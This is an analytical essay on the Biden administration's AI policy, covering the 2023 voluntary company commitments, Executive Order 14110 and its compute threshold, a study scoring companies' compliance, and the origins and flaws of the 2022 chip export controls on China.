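Accounts in which Biden is present and a danger is named usually involve deception, such as a fake photograph, a cloned voice or a grandmother losing her savings. The accounts about biological weapons concern his cabinet and staff. Apart from the film, no account describes the president worrying about a pandemic or about losing control of an AI system. "Enormous danger" could have meant either of those, fraud or unemployment.

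These harms can be serious without being catastrophic risks. Reed's worry about trust comes closest, because a society where nobody can believe a recording would be in real trouble. But a president who feared that would have had reason to ask for labels on AI content, and no particular reason to ask about virus synthesis.

In these accounts, Biden's aides do not say that catastrophic risk persuaded him to act. But the order was not necessarily mainly about fraud. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, which Biden's alarm about fakes does not explain. The most likely explanation is that his alarm made the work urgent, and officials with other worries wrote many of the provisions. Reed told Sidecar that some of his colleagues had been worrying about AI before ChatGPT, particularly on national security grounds, so they would not have needed a demonstration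 to persuade them.

The anecdotes may give an incomplete picture of what persuaded Biden. Reed and Prabhakar were speaking to reporters for a general audience, and a scam telephone call is easier to explain than a pathogen. Biden may also have had classified briefings on biological weapons or cyberattacks that no aide could describe to the AP. The lack of anecdotes about such threats is therefore only modest evidence that catastrophic risk did not influence him. Notes from the two cabinet meetings might reveal more, especially if they include Biden's response when somebody asked the chatbot for a bioweapon.

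## The social media lesson and the choice of voluntary commitments first

When Biden's officials explain why the government had to act on AI in 2023, they mostly point to its failure on social media. According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden believed that the government was late to address the risks of social media and that young Americans now have mental health problems as a result. Zients told them the president had said, "We have to move as fast, if not faster than the technology itself."

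Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The government was late to regulate social media.
2. AI resembles social media in the respects that matter.
3. Earlier rules would have reduced the harm.
4. Congress would not pass rules for AI in time.
5. So the White House had to use its own powers.

Officials usually state only one or two of these steps at a time, but the conclusion depends on all of them, and some are much better supported than others.

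### Late on social media

Biden was making this argument before he signed the order. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), he told his science advisers on 4 April 2023 that social media had already shown "the harm that powerful technologies can do without the right safeguards in place", and he mentioned hopelessness among young people in particular. According to the American Presidency Project, he made the same point in San Francisco that June. He made it again on 21 July when he announced the companies' promises. In April and June, his remedy was a law on data privacy. He asked Congress for one right after making the point, repeating a request from his State of the Union address.

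Reed had held the view for longer. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, which Politico Magazine published three days after the signing, describes him travelling to Silicon Valley with Biden during the Obama years and finding its leaders dismissive of worries about their effect on the world. He tried to get children's privacy into one of Obama's State of the Union addresses, without much success. In October 2020 he and Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, published an essay that called the internet "nasty, brutal, and lawless". They proposed replacing Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Reed wrote this more than two years before anyone asked him to explain an AI policy, so hindsight doesn't explain his view well.

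Critics of the AI policy mostly accept this part of the argument. *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, a report from the signing ceremony in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes the government's "near-total inattention" to the large platforms and concludes that it was now regulating AI at the right time, but sharply criticizes its approach.

### Whether AI is like social media

Reed saw the technology industry behaving with AI as it had with social media. He told Politico Magazine that technology companies had escaped scrutiny because "it's complicated to understand", and he thought policymakers needed only common sense to judge what was good about a product and what wasn't. He also expected AI to do more of the damage he blamed on social media, by making it harder to tell what is real. Tristan Harris encouraged the comparison when he told Reed that society had already lost its first battle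 with AI, over the algorithms that choose what people see on Facebook and TikTok.

However, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* presents Reed as thinking that hardly anyone twenty years ago could predict how large the effects of social media would be, whereas by 2023 everyone seemed to understand that AI's would be massive. This helps Reed's case in one way, because the government could no longer plead ignorance. But it also means that the government faced a different problem from its predecessors, who had overlooked a danger, because Reed's colleagues had to choose among several dangers that people were loudly describing.

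The AI companies also behaved differently from the social media companies. Platformer credits Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with pushing "early and loudly for regulation", to avoid ending up like the social media executives who had to ask Congress for forgiveness. Whether regulators welcome that help or are suspicious of it, the history of social media is a poor guide to handling companies that ask for rules.

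Rob Atkinson rejected the alarm behind the comparison. He had worked closely with Reed in the late 1990s and later became president of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an industry-friendly think tank. "We're in a tech panic cycle," he told Politico Magazine, adding that the White House should have been "the voice of reason and caution" instead of joining in. His remark raises a fair question about which precedent to use. Someone who reasons from social media alone will conclude that governments act too late, but someone who starts from a technology whose critics exaggerated its dangers might conclude the opposite. The officials do not explain why social media is the right precedent, except that they had lived through it.

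Harris answered the charge of panic by saying that AI was learning so fast that government had to get ahead of it, even without knowing exactly what it might do. That argument would justify almost any measure at almost any time. Reed has a better defence in what the administration did, because a panicking government would hardly have asked the companies for their own ideas and then accepted promises with no penalty for breaking them.

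### Whether earlier rules would have helped

Officials offer little evidence for the counterfactual claim that earlier rules would have reduced social media's harm. Miguel Cardona, Biden's education secretary, came closest to stating it at a White House conference in June 2024. Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, quotes him wondering what effect early safeguards on social media might have had on "what we consider now a youth mental health crisis", but the evidence he gave would not support a much stronger claim.

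Section 230 is an awkward case for the officials because it was an early intervention. Congress passed it in the Clinton years, before Facebook existed, and Reed came to believe it had made matters worse by protecting companies from the consequences of their actions. If he was right, Washington's trouble with the internet was partly that it acted early and chose badly. So the history supports early action on AI only if the government also has some idea of which action to take.

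### Congress and the privacy bill

Recent experience supported Reed's doubts about Congress. In the summer of 2022, Congress seemed close to passing comprehensive privacy rules. Tim Wu, who oversaw competition policy at the White House, recalled Reed saying that a privacy law "should be like pushing on an open door". But Republicans insisted that a federal law should override California's, which Reed had helped to write. Californian Democrats, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, were unwilling to give up their state's law for one that might be weaker. By the end of the year the bill had failed. Wu called Congress "the world's greatest football-snatcher-awayer" and Reed "a legislative realist".

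But *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* also reports that the White House chose not to force the issue because it needed congressional leaders for other priorities, so it never learned what Congress would have done under serious pressure. Some members also had a substantive reason to protect a state law that Reed admired, so Congress was not simply slow.

Reed's doubt did hold up well as a forecast about AI, though. When Biden signed the order, Congress was still in the early stages of debating safeguards, and Prabhakar told Hendrix in June 2024 that the White House was continuing to "pound the table" for legislation on privacy and other protections against AI's harms. The officials did not claim that the president could do without Congress. Biden said on 21 July 2023 that managing AI's risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's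 *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

### From a request to a set of promises

The White House acted alone because Congress was slow, and officials cite time as the reason it began with voluntary promises instead of an order. At the May 2023 meeting, the administration told the four company heads to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document laying out what they might agree to. The White House also held a separate meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Axios' *Zients hints at last-minute Biden action on AI* credits both Zients and Reed with working to persuade companies to sign.

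Reed had bargained with technology companies before. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, was funding a California ballot initiative on data privacy, and state legislators wanted a bill that would satisfy him without provoking Silicon Valley to kill it. Reed realized Apple might be willing to negotiate. A senator leaving his office at three or four in the morning found Reed at a borrowed desk, going over the wording. Reed concluded from his years with Common Sense Media that government and campaigners could compel technology companies to write new rules for their own industry.

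In California, the companies bargained under the threat of a ballot initiative, and the result was a law. The prospect of an executive order may have put similar pressure on them in 2023, since the White House announced the order and the companies' voluntary commitments together, but nobody could enforce those commitments.

The seven companies made eight promises. They agreed to "red-team" their models, which means attacking a system to find out how it might fail or be misused. They would do this internally and with outside experts, and would look at biological and cyber dangers as well as harms to society. They agreed to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, against hackers and their own staff. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies also agreed to make it easier for outsiders to find and report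 vulnerabilities.

The companies promised to develop ways, such as watermarking, for users to tell when AI had made something. This promise covered sound and images, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explains, so it didn't apply to ChatGPT's written answers. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, publish what their systems could and couldn't do, study AI's effects on society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

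The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promises about particular models to those more powerful than any the industry had released, naming GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2 among the released models. CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, pointed out that this excluded GPT-4 itself, everything weaker, and apparently also systems built for narrow purposes. Biden said that the companies would carry out their promises "immediately", but the promises about testing applied to models that the public had not yet seen.

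The clause makes sense if the worry is catastrophic risk, because dangerous new abilities are most likely to appear in new, more powerful models. It makes much less sense as a response to cloned voices and fake photographs, which people were already making with existing tools. It fits the worries of Reed's security-minded colleagues better than his own.

When eight more companies joined in September, the administration changed which models the commitments covered. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies them to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The administration probably made the change because several of the new companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not competing to build the world's most powerful model, so the July wording might never have covered any of their models. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

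### The executive order

While the companies were signing, the administration was working on its own rules. By the autumn Reed was chairing a meeting of senior officials on AI in the Roosevelt Room, scheduled for three times a week. Sullivan and Prabhakar attended regularly, as did Lael Brainard, the director of the National Economic Council, and Shuwanza Goff, who handled relations with Congress. Security officials were mainly concerned about Chinese and Russian military uses of AI, while economic officials feared that foreign governments would overburden American companies with rules, some inspired by America's own. Biden gave the cabinet questions to study, including how to classify the power of new models, and told it in early October that AI would affect the work of every department.

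The frequency of the meetings is decent evidence that the president was serious about speed. His last review of the text was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in the same week as a mass shooting in Maine and during the war between Israel and Hamas.

The order Biden signed on 30 October ran to 111 pages by Politico's count. It directed NIST to create standards for ensuring AI systems are safe before release, and the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. It also directed agencies to assess whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other parts dealt with privacy, consumer protection and workers' rights, and one called on the housing secretary to look into AI systems that screen tenants. Most of these were instructions to the government itself, with deadlines of 90 to 365 days, and the safety and security tasks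 were due first.

The main duty on companies rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Biden used it to make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results and other information with the government. Boak and O'Brien describe a duty to share results, while Platformer reports that companies also had to carry out tests. A company that only has to share its results could run very few tests and still comply.

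The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A computer doing a billion billion of them every second would take a little over three years to reach the threshold. The threshold is based on the total number of operations used in training, so a company can't avoid it by using slower chips for longer.

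Officials could not directly measure how dangerous a future model would be, so the order used compute as a substitute. Developers can calculate compute in advance, and more of it has usually meant a more capable model. The threshold of 10^26 operations was above the compute used for GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time, as Platformer notes, so the order was aimed at the next generation, just as the July promises were. But a fixed threshold is harder to avoid than a comparison with the leader. Under the July wording, a company slightly behind its rivals could argue that none of its models counted, whereas the order would cover any model it trained with more than 10^26 operations.

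In Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order*, Daniel Ho of Stanford noted that Washington had struggled to carry out earlier executive orders on AI. The administration could partly answer that concern by the following summer, when agencies reported in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that they had finished every task due within 270 days on schedule, although this was their own assessment. The administration had no answer to the risk that the next president would cancel the order, as Trump did less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

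### The charge that the promises were toothless

Within days of the July announcement, the privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the promises were not enough and came with no method of holding the companies accountable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* was friendlier, calling them a starting point that could not replace binding obligations. The White House agreed on that last point, and in September it described the promises as a "bridge to government action". They were written to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

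When critics called the voluntary commitments toothless, officials replied that this was what was possible in a month. In effect, officials were arguing that weak promises in July were better than strong rules much later. This is a reasonable defence of making the promises voluntary, because binding rules take longer and the executive order did follow three months later.

The White House gave the companies a month to offer their ideas, but the announcement came eleven weeks after the meeting. A shortage of time doesn't explain why nobody set up a way to check on the companies. A sentence asking each of them to publish a progress report after six months would not have taken long to write, though the companies might have refused to sign it. The administration had a second chance in September, when it rewrote the clause on scope, but it still didn't add any monitoring.

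Platformer makes a related complaint about the whole approach, that "the AI industry is being regulated largely on its own terms". The order created more paperwork for developers but few real hurdles. Reed had complained that Washington was too compliant with social media companies, so it is a little odd that he began by asking AI companies what rules they would like. He could reply that he asked for ideas without promising to adopt them, and that the order went further than the July document by requiring something the companies had only promised to do.

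### Whether the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. The researchers turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and asked them of all sixteen companies. A company scored a point if it had published evidence by 31 December 2024 that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

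The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%.

The results varied greatly between promises:

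| Subject | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Testing | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk the commitments named |
| Security of model weights | The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities by outsiders | The average was 34%, and eight companies scored zero |
| Sharing information with government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored, through agreements with the AI Safety Institute |
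| Watermarking | The average was 92%, or 84% among the eight companies that made audio or image models |

The two figures for watermarking differ because a company that made no audio or image models got full marks for having nothing to label.

A company could score zero in this study without breaking its word. Apart from the promise to report publicly on their systems, the companies had not agreed to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had published something on each question about weights. They also scored some items leniently. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% could therefore understate or overstate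 what the companies did.

It is a better measure of how much the public could know, and on that question it supports EPIC. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Some of the commitments were "real" and "concrete", as Biden had called them, but "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" are so vague that Wang and colleagues had to invent their own standard for what counted.

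The scores also don't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies did better partly because the commitments matched how they already worked. If the companies largely promised to do what they were already doing, that would help explain how Reed's office got an agreement so quickly.

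MIT Technology Review reached similar conclusions in an earlier, rougher check. It asked the original seven companies what they had done by the first anniversary of the July announcement, and all but Inflection replied. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

### Deception, children and catastrophic risk

It isn't obvious that the social media lesson supports much of what the administration asked of companies. The lesson is about harms such as loneliness, bullying and lies, which built up visibly over years, whereas those requests concerned biological weapons and cyberattacks.

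A woman who puts off seeing a dentist until she loses a tooth might then resolve to have her car's brakes checked on time. Her resolution is sensible, and a brake failure could hurt her more than losing a tooth did. But she learned nothing about brakes from losing the tooth, and somebody has to inspect them to find out whether they need work.

The lesson that governments shouldn't wait until harm is obvious applies more strongly to catastrophic risk than to social media. A country can pass a privacy law ten years late and still do some good, but rules on dangerous pathogens would be of little use after a pandemic had begun. Officials still needed separate evidence that AI makes a pandemic more likely and that test reports would help prevent one, because the history of Facebook couldn't show either.

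Reed told Politico Magazine that his job was "to lose sleep over both" kinds of danger, and that he thought Biden agreed that both sides of the argument were right. He said the White House was worried about homemade bioweapons but "just as worried about what scammers can do".

The order supports Reed's claim to the extent that it contains provisions of both kinds. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit with ties to the industry, had spent part of the summer trying to keep the White House's attention on present harms such as biased algorithms, and she said she was "thrilled" with the result. But an order can include everyone's concerns without settling which should come first when staff and money run short. Politico's reporters, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), thought the order's size suggested an attempt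 to "paper over" the tension between Washington's rival camps on AI. Reed's remark about losing sleep over both is an honest description of his job, but it doesn't show how he divided his time between them.

Prabhakar later told Hendrix that people had wondered in 2023 what the first massive harm from generative AI would be, and that it turned out to be fake nude images, mostly of women and girls. The administration responded as it had before, by asking companies to act while it waited for Congress. She called this the fastest response possible, though she also mentioned payment companies that weren't enforcing their existing rules against handling such business. Her answer supports Reed's worry about deception and online abuse, but is weak evidence about catastrophic risk either way, because nobody expected the rarest harm to come first.

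## The claim to have acted early on computing power

When Biden officials say they acted early, they rely mainly on the chip controls of October 2022. The voluntary commitments and the executive order came later, after ChatGPT had made AI a public concern. Buchanan made the argument most fully to ChinaTalk in late 2025. In his account, a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, drove progress in AI. They "spent 2021 and 2022 getting the export controls into place", and so acted "before the whole world woke up".

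Buchanan named himself, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Chhabra was the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and appeared under that title at Brookings' *Global China* (2022) event a week before the controls came out. Sullivan had created Chhabra's office, and Buchanan credited Sullivan with giving the group "a lot of rope".

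Buchanan claims outright that the group foresaw how much computing power would matter and acted on that belief. Any claim that the administration thereby dealt early with the dangers of frontier AI needs separate evidence.

### Scaling laws

Buchanan says his conviction formed between 2018 and 2020, when "the scaling laws crystallized". A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. Researchers train a series of increasingly large models and measure their errors. If the errors fall along a smooth curve, researchers can extend the curve to estimate how a bigger model will perform before anyone pays to build it.

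In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 errors on a test, and every tenfold increase in compute cuts its errors by a fifth. Ten times the compute brings the errors down to 80, a hundred times to 64, and a thousand times to about 51. The improvement is predictable, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. A developer with a hundredth of its rival's compute would have a model that still made 80 errors when the rival's made 51. It could catch up only by finding a better way to train its models.

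In a 2020 essay, Buchanan cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute used for the leading AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. That is a doubling about every four months. Moore's law, under which chips tend to double in power every two years, would have produced only an eightfold increase in that time. Much of the rest came from running many chips at once and from designing chips specially for machine learning. Progress therefore depended on how many advanced chips a developer could get, which a government can limit by restricting chip sales.

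However, a scaling law predicts errors on a test, not when a model could help someone design a pathogen. A person could have been right about compute in 2020 without having any view on catastrophic risk.

### What the group had written before taking office

Buchanan published that essay in Foreign Affairs in August 2020, and the magazine Majalla has reprinted it in full as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He argued that AI depended on data, algorithms and compute, and that policymakers paid too little attention to compute because they thought of it as "a boring commodity". The United States and its allies had a large advantage in compute. With Japan and the Netherlands, the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China imported 84 percent of its chips. He recommended that Washington consider restricting exports of certain processors or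 the machines that make them, and warned that it was probably running out of time to do so.

His future colleagues had made similar arguments that year, according to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. In February, Chhabra and his co-authors recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate their terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. In April, Khan and a co-author argued for controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for the best chips. All three men worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, also joined the Biden White House. McGuire came from the State Department and had worked on the final report of a congressional commission on AI, which also called for controls on chipmaking equipment.

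This is unusually good evidence of foresight rather than hindsight bias. The future officials stated a specific belief and proposed a specific remedy in print in 2020, before they had any power to act and more than two years before ChatGPT.

It is weaker evidence that only this group saw what was coming. Several people from one think tank are not independent forecasters, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many people had worked out the theory by 2019 and 2020. The idea of using chips against China was also older. The Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands in 2018 to block the sale of a $150 million chipmaking machine, and in 2020 it tried to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Those measures did not depend on expectations about advanced AI, and it was Buchanan and his colleagues who connected the chips to AI.

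Buchanan also sounds more certain now than he did then. He told ChinaTalk that his view was "always maximalist", but his 2020 essay cautioned that export controls might bring diminishing returns, because a lack of Western competition could help China build its own industry. He thought limiting equipment might be the most promising approach, since China would find the machines harder to develop itself. He may have become a maximalist by the time he reached the White House a few months later, or he may have forgotten his doubts, as people tend to do when they turn out to be right.

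### From the proposals to the rule

WIRED interviewed more than ten former officials and policy experts, some of them anonymously, to reconstruct how the proposals became policy. One former official recalled that work on restricting chipmaking equipment began during the transition, before Biden took office. In 2021 the group began to seek support for restricting advanced chips as well, because stopping China from making them would achieve little if Chinese developers could buy them from American companies.

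Alan Estevez, a former Pentagon official, took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in the spring of 2022. Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. The department announced the controls about six months later.

Sullivan had by then described the aim in public, saying in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) that in certain technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade, along with biotechnology and clean energy. Earlier officials had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in chips, which meant Washington could let China buy better chips as American ones improved. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no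 reason to raise the limit on what China can buy, so the gap widens with every new generation of American chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a licence before sending China certain advanced chips or computers containing them, and officials were to refuse most applications by default. The chips included Nvidia's A100, as Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) notes. The Bureau also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or software, so factories outside the United States could not freely supply the chips either.

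The rule restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced processors and memory, and limited the help Americans could give those factories. The Bureau imposed the equipment restrictions without first inviting public comment, citing the "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

The administration acted on the group's belief despite the economic risks. Nvidia stood to lose sales in a huge market, and officials worried that China might retaliate against Apple or cut off supplies of critical minerals. Japan and the Netherlands had not agreed to matching controls, so American equipment makers would lose business that Japanese and Dutch companies could pick up. The White House went ahead before the two allies signed an agreement in January 2023.

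There was also resistance inside the government. Estevez recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more products, while the Commerce Department wanted narrower rules. He says he and Chhabra "argued all the time" but agreed on the direction. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was more sceptical. Towards the end of Biden's term she told *The Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and called the controls "speed bumps".

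The controls came before the public took much interest in AI. But they also came 26 months after Buchanan warned of a closing window in August 2020, and Biden was in office for the last 20 of those months. That was slow by the group's own standard of urgency. Buchanan attributes the delay to other crises and to the interagency process, some of which he defends.

### Whether the controls addressed the dangers of frontier AI

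Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Buchanan said officials had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons, "cryptologic modeling" (which includes codebreaking) and other uses of the same chips. He called the policy long overdue whatever anyone thought about AGI.

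The Bureau's reasons in the rule are largely consistent with that. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, make faster military decisions, improve its signals intelligence and monitor its citizens. Sullivan had raised the monitoring of citizens in a July 2021 speech, describing how China combined hundreds of millions of cameras with high-performance computing (White House, 2021). In this reasoning, the danger comes from the Chinese state, which uses AI as a tool.

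Some officials privately had other dangers in mind. Some former officials told WIRED they were explicitly thinking about AGI, and others about particular abilities such as automated hacking or the design of biological weapons. Others said their concerns had little to do with AI, and pointed to a Chinese supercomputer used to develop hypersonic missiles. Some feared that a powerful AI system could help build a better one, so whoever got ahead would keep extending their lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Matheny had earlier done research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on existential risks, the catastrophic risks that threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

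These accounts are compatible with Buchanan's. He is saying that the policy was justified without any assumption about AGI, and a policy can be justified on narrow grounds even if some of its authors had broader ones. But if the controls made sense without any belief about very powerful AI, the decision to impose them is poor evidence that the government as a whole took the dangers of very powerful AI seriously.

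According to WIRED, even the officials who were thinking about AGI were worried that China would reach it first. The 2022 export controls did not limit what OpenAI or Google could train. Keeping chips out of China may have reduced the danger from Chinese AI, but if an American model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, the controls would not prevent it. *Transformer* says that the controls covered model weights as well as chips, but the Commerce Department's summary of the rules lists no such restriction.

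A better argument for connecting the controls to safety is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to test its models carefully before releasing them, because a short delay will not let its rival overtake it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defence of building a lead in compute was that it "buys us time", adding that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". He was mainly urging the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but the reasoning applies equally to safety.

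On that argument, the controls were preparation for safety policy, so their value depends on what the administration did next. Companies did not promise the White House any safety tests until nine months after the controls. Treating AI as a race can also work against safety, because a company that believes it must stay ahead of China has a reason to test less.

After the administration updated the controls in October 2023, at least one official explained them differently. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, had justified the original controls by citing Chinese supercomputers, surveillance and military modernisation. In WTTL's *Thea Kendler discusses the Oct 17th rules*, she still emphasised China's military when explaining the update, but added the "dangerous absolute capabilities that could emerge from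 future AI models". Her department still presented the update as a response to Chinese military modernisation in the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

Kendler's change of emphasis could mean that officials had become more worried about frontier models, or that they found it easier to talk about that worry after ChatGPT. The department was already considering AI by 2022. Its announcement that October mentioned earlier company-specific restrictions on chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". But if the controls were meant to keep China from training frontier models, they had a large gap, because a Chinese developer could rent computing power over the internet without importing any chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the October 2023 rules still did not fully address this and that the Bureau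 was asking for comments on it.

Officials eventually applied their belief about compute to domestic safety policy. Executive Order 14110 required reports from developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. By the figures in Buchanan's 2020 essay, OpenAI's GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23, roughly a three-hundredth of that. The order is much stronger evidence than the chip controls are that officials connected compute with dangerous models, but it was issued after ChatGPT's release.

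### The Situation Room exercise

Sullivan held an exercise in 2022 that might show more concern about advanced AI than the rule does. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that he brought several agencies together in the White House Situation Room to plan for a US-China AI arms race. They considered outcomes from trade wars to real wars, and possibly the arrival of AGI.

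If AGI was among the scenarios, senior officials were discussing it around the time of the chip controls, which would support Buchanan's account that the White House took AI seriously before the public did. But the details and results are classified. *The Verge* does not give the month, so the exercise could have shaped the controls, followed them, or taken place after ChatGPT's release. It also does not say who took part. Its interviewer learned of the exercise from an interview Sullivan gave to *Time* the year before, so the two public accounts have the same source.

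Sullivan revealed one assumption behind the scenarios when the interviewer asked whether any of them had the private sector's interests winning out over the government's. He replied that they had presumed the export controls would continue, and that perhaps this was "a failure of imagination on my part", since Trump had by then loosened them. The admission is credible because it doesn't flatter him. It also suggests that the planners thought more about how China might respond to American policy than about how a later American president might change it.

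### What the officials would do differently

Both Buchanan and Sullivan admit to technical mistakes. One criterion in the 2022 rule was interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. This seemed sensible because training a large model requires many chips to work together. But Nvidia designed a chip for the Chinese market with a slower interconnect that kept it just inside the limits. In his own ChinaTalk interview, Sullivan conceded that the criterion "didn't make sense".

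In 2023 the administration adopted a measure based on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. A manufacturer can't lower that figure just by slowing the connections between chips. Buchanan said he would have used this measure from the start. The new rules took effect on 17 November 2023, almost thirteen months after the original chip restrictions. In the meantime, Nvidia could legally sell chips to China that the policy's designers had wanted to block.

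The controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Buchanan also wishes had come sooner, followed a couple of years after the first ones.

The decision on chipmaking equipment may have mattered more. The administration applied the foreign direct product rule to chips, but negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands over equipment. Buchanan said the alternative was to use the same rule to "essentially blanket ban" equipment exports to China. Chinese companies stockpiled machines during the negotiations, and Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, told both men that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls came in. The policy was therefore weak on equipment, which Buchanan had thought in 2020 was the most promising thing to restrict.

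Sullivan admits that the administration made an error on interconnect speed, but he offers justifications for two other choices. He concedes that China got more equipment because the administration worked with its allies instead of coercing them, but he is not sure that this was wrong. If Washington bullied its allies, he argues, they might comply now but reduce their dependence on the United States later, though he says he can't prove this. He also defends stopping short of a total cut-off, because China might have retaliated severely and because he wanted to restrict only technology with real importance for national security, an approach he calls "small yard, high fence".

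Enforcement was another weakness. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best objection to the controls, which he never heard at the time, was that the government could not enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security was "chronically underfunded", and a restricted Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary. He rejected the objection, arguing that the government could have built up its capacity, and said he would have strengthened enforcement. The objection was stronger than he allowed. TIME reports that China stockpiled thousands of chips with the help of an international smuggling network, despite the 2022 controls.

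Buchanan's regrets are that the administration didn't do more and didn't act sooner. Raimondo's doubt is more fundamental, because if China will catch up regardless, better parameters would only have delayed it further. Sullivan's best evidence against her is a point he made to *The Verge*, that the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has repeatedly named chips as its main constraint. A Chinese executive has little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, so his complaint suggests that the controls slowed at least one important developer, though it doesn't show by how much.

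### The hiring documents and the charge of conflicting interests

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) used records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to describe how the group had entered the government. The records show that Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, hired Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it each month.

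The charge of a conflict of interest is based on CSET and Anthropic having a funder in common. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that provided almost all of its funding. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first fundraising round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, had complained about such appointments, arguing that large AI companies were influencing policy from the inside.

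Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked Matheny for comment through the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he now runs, but printed none. It acknowledged that ties to CSET do not show that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

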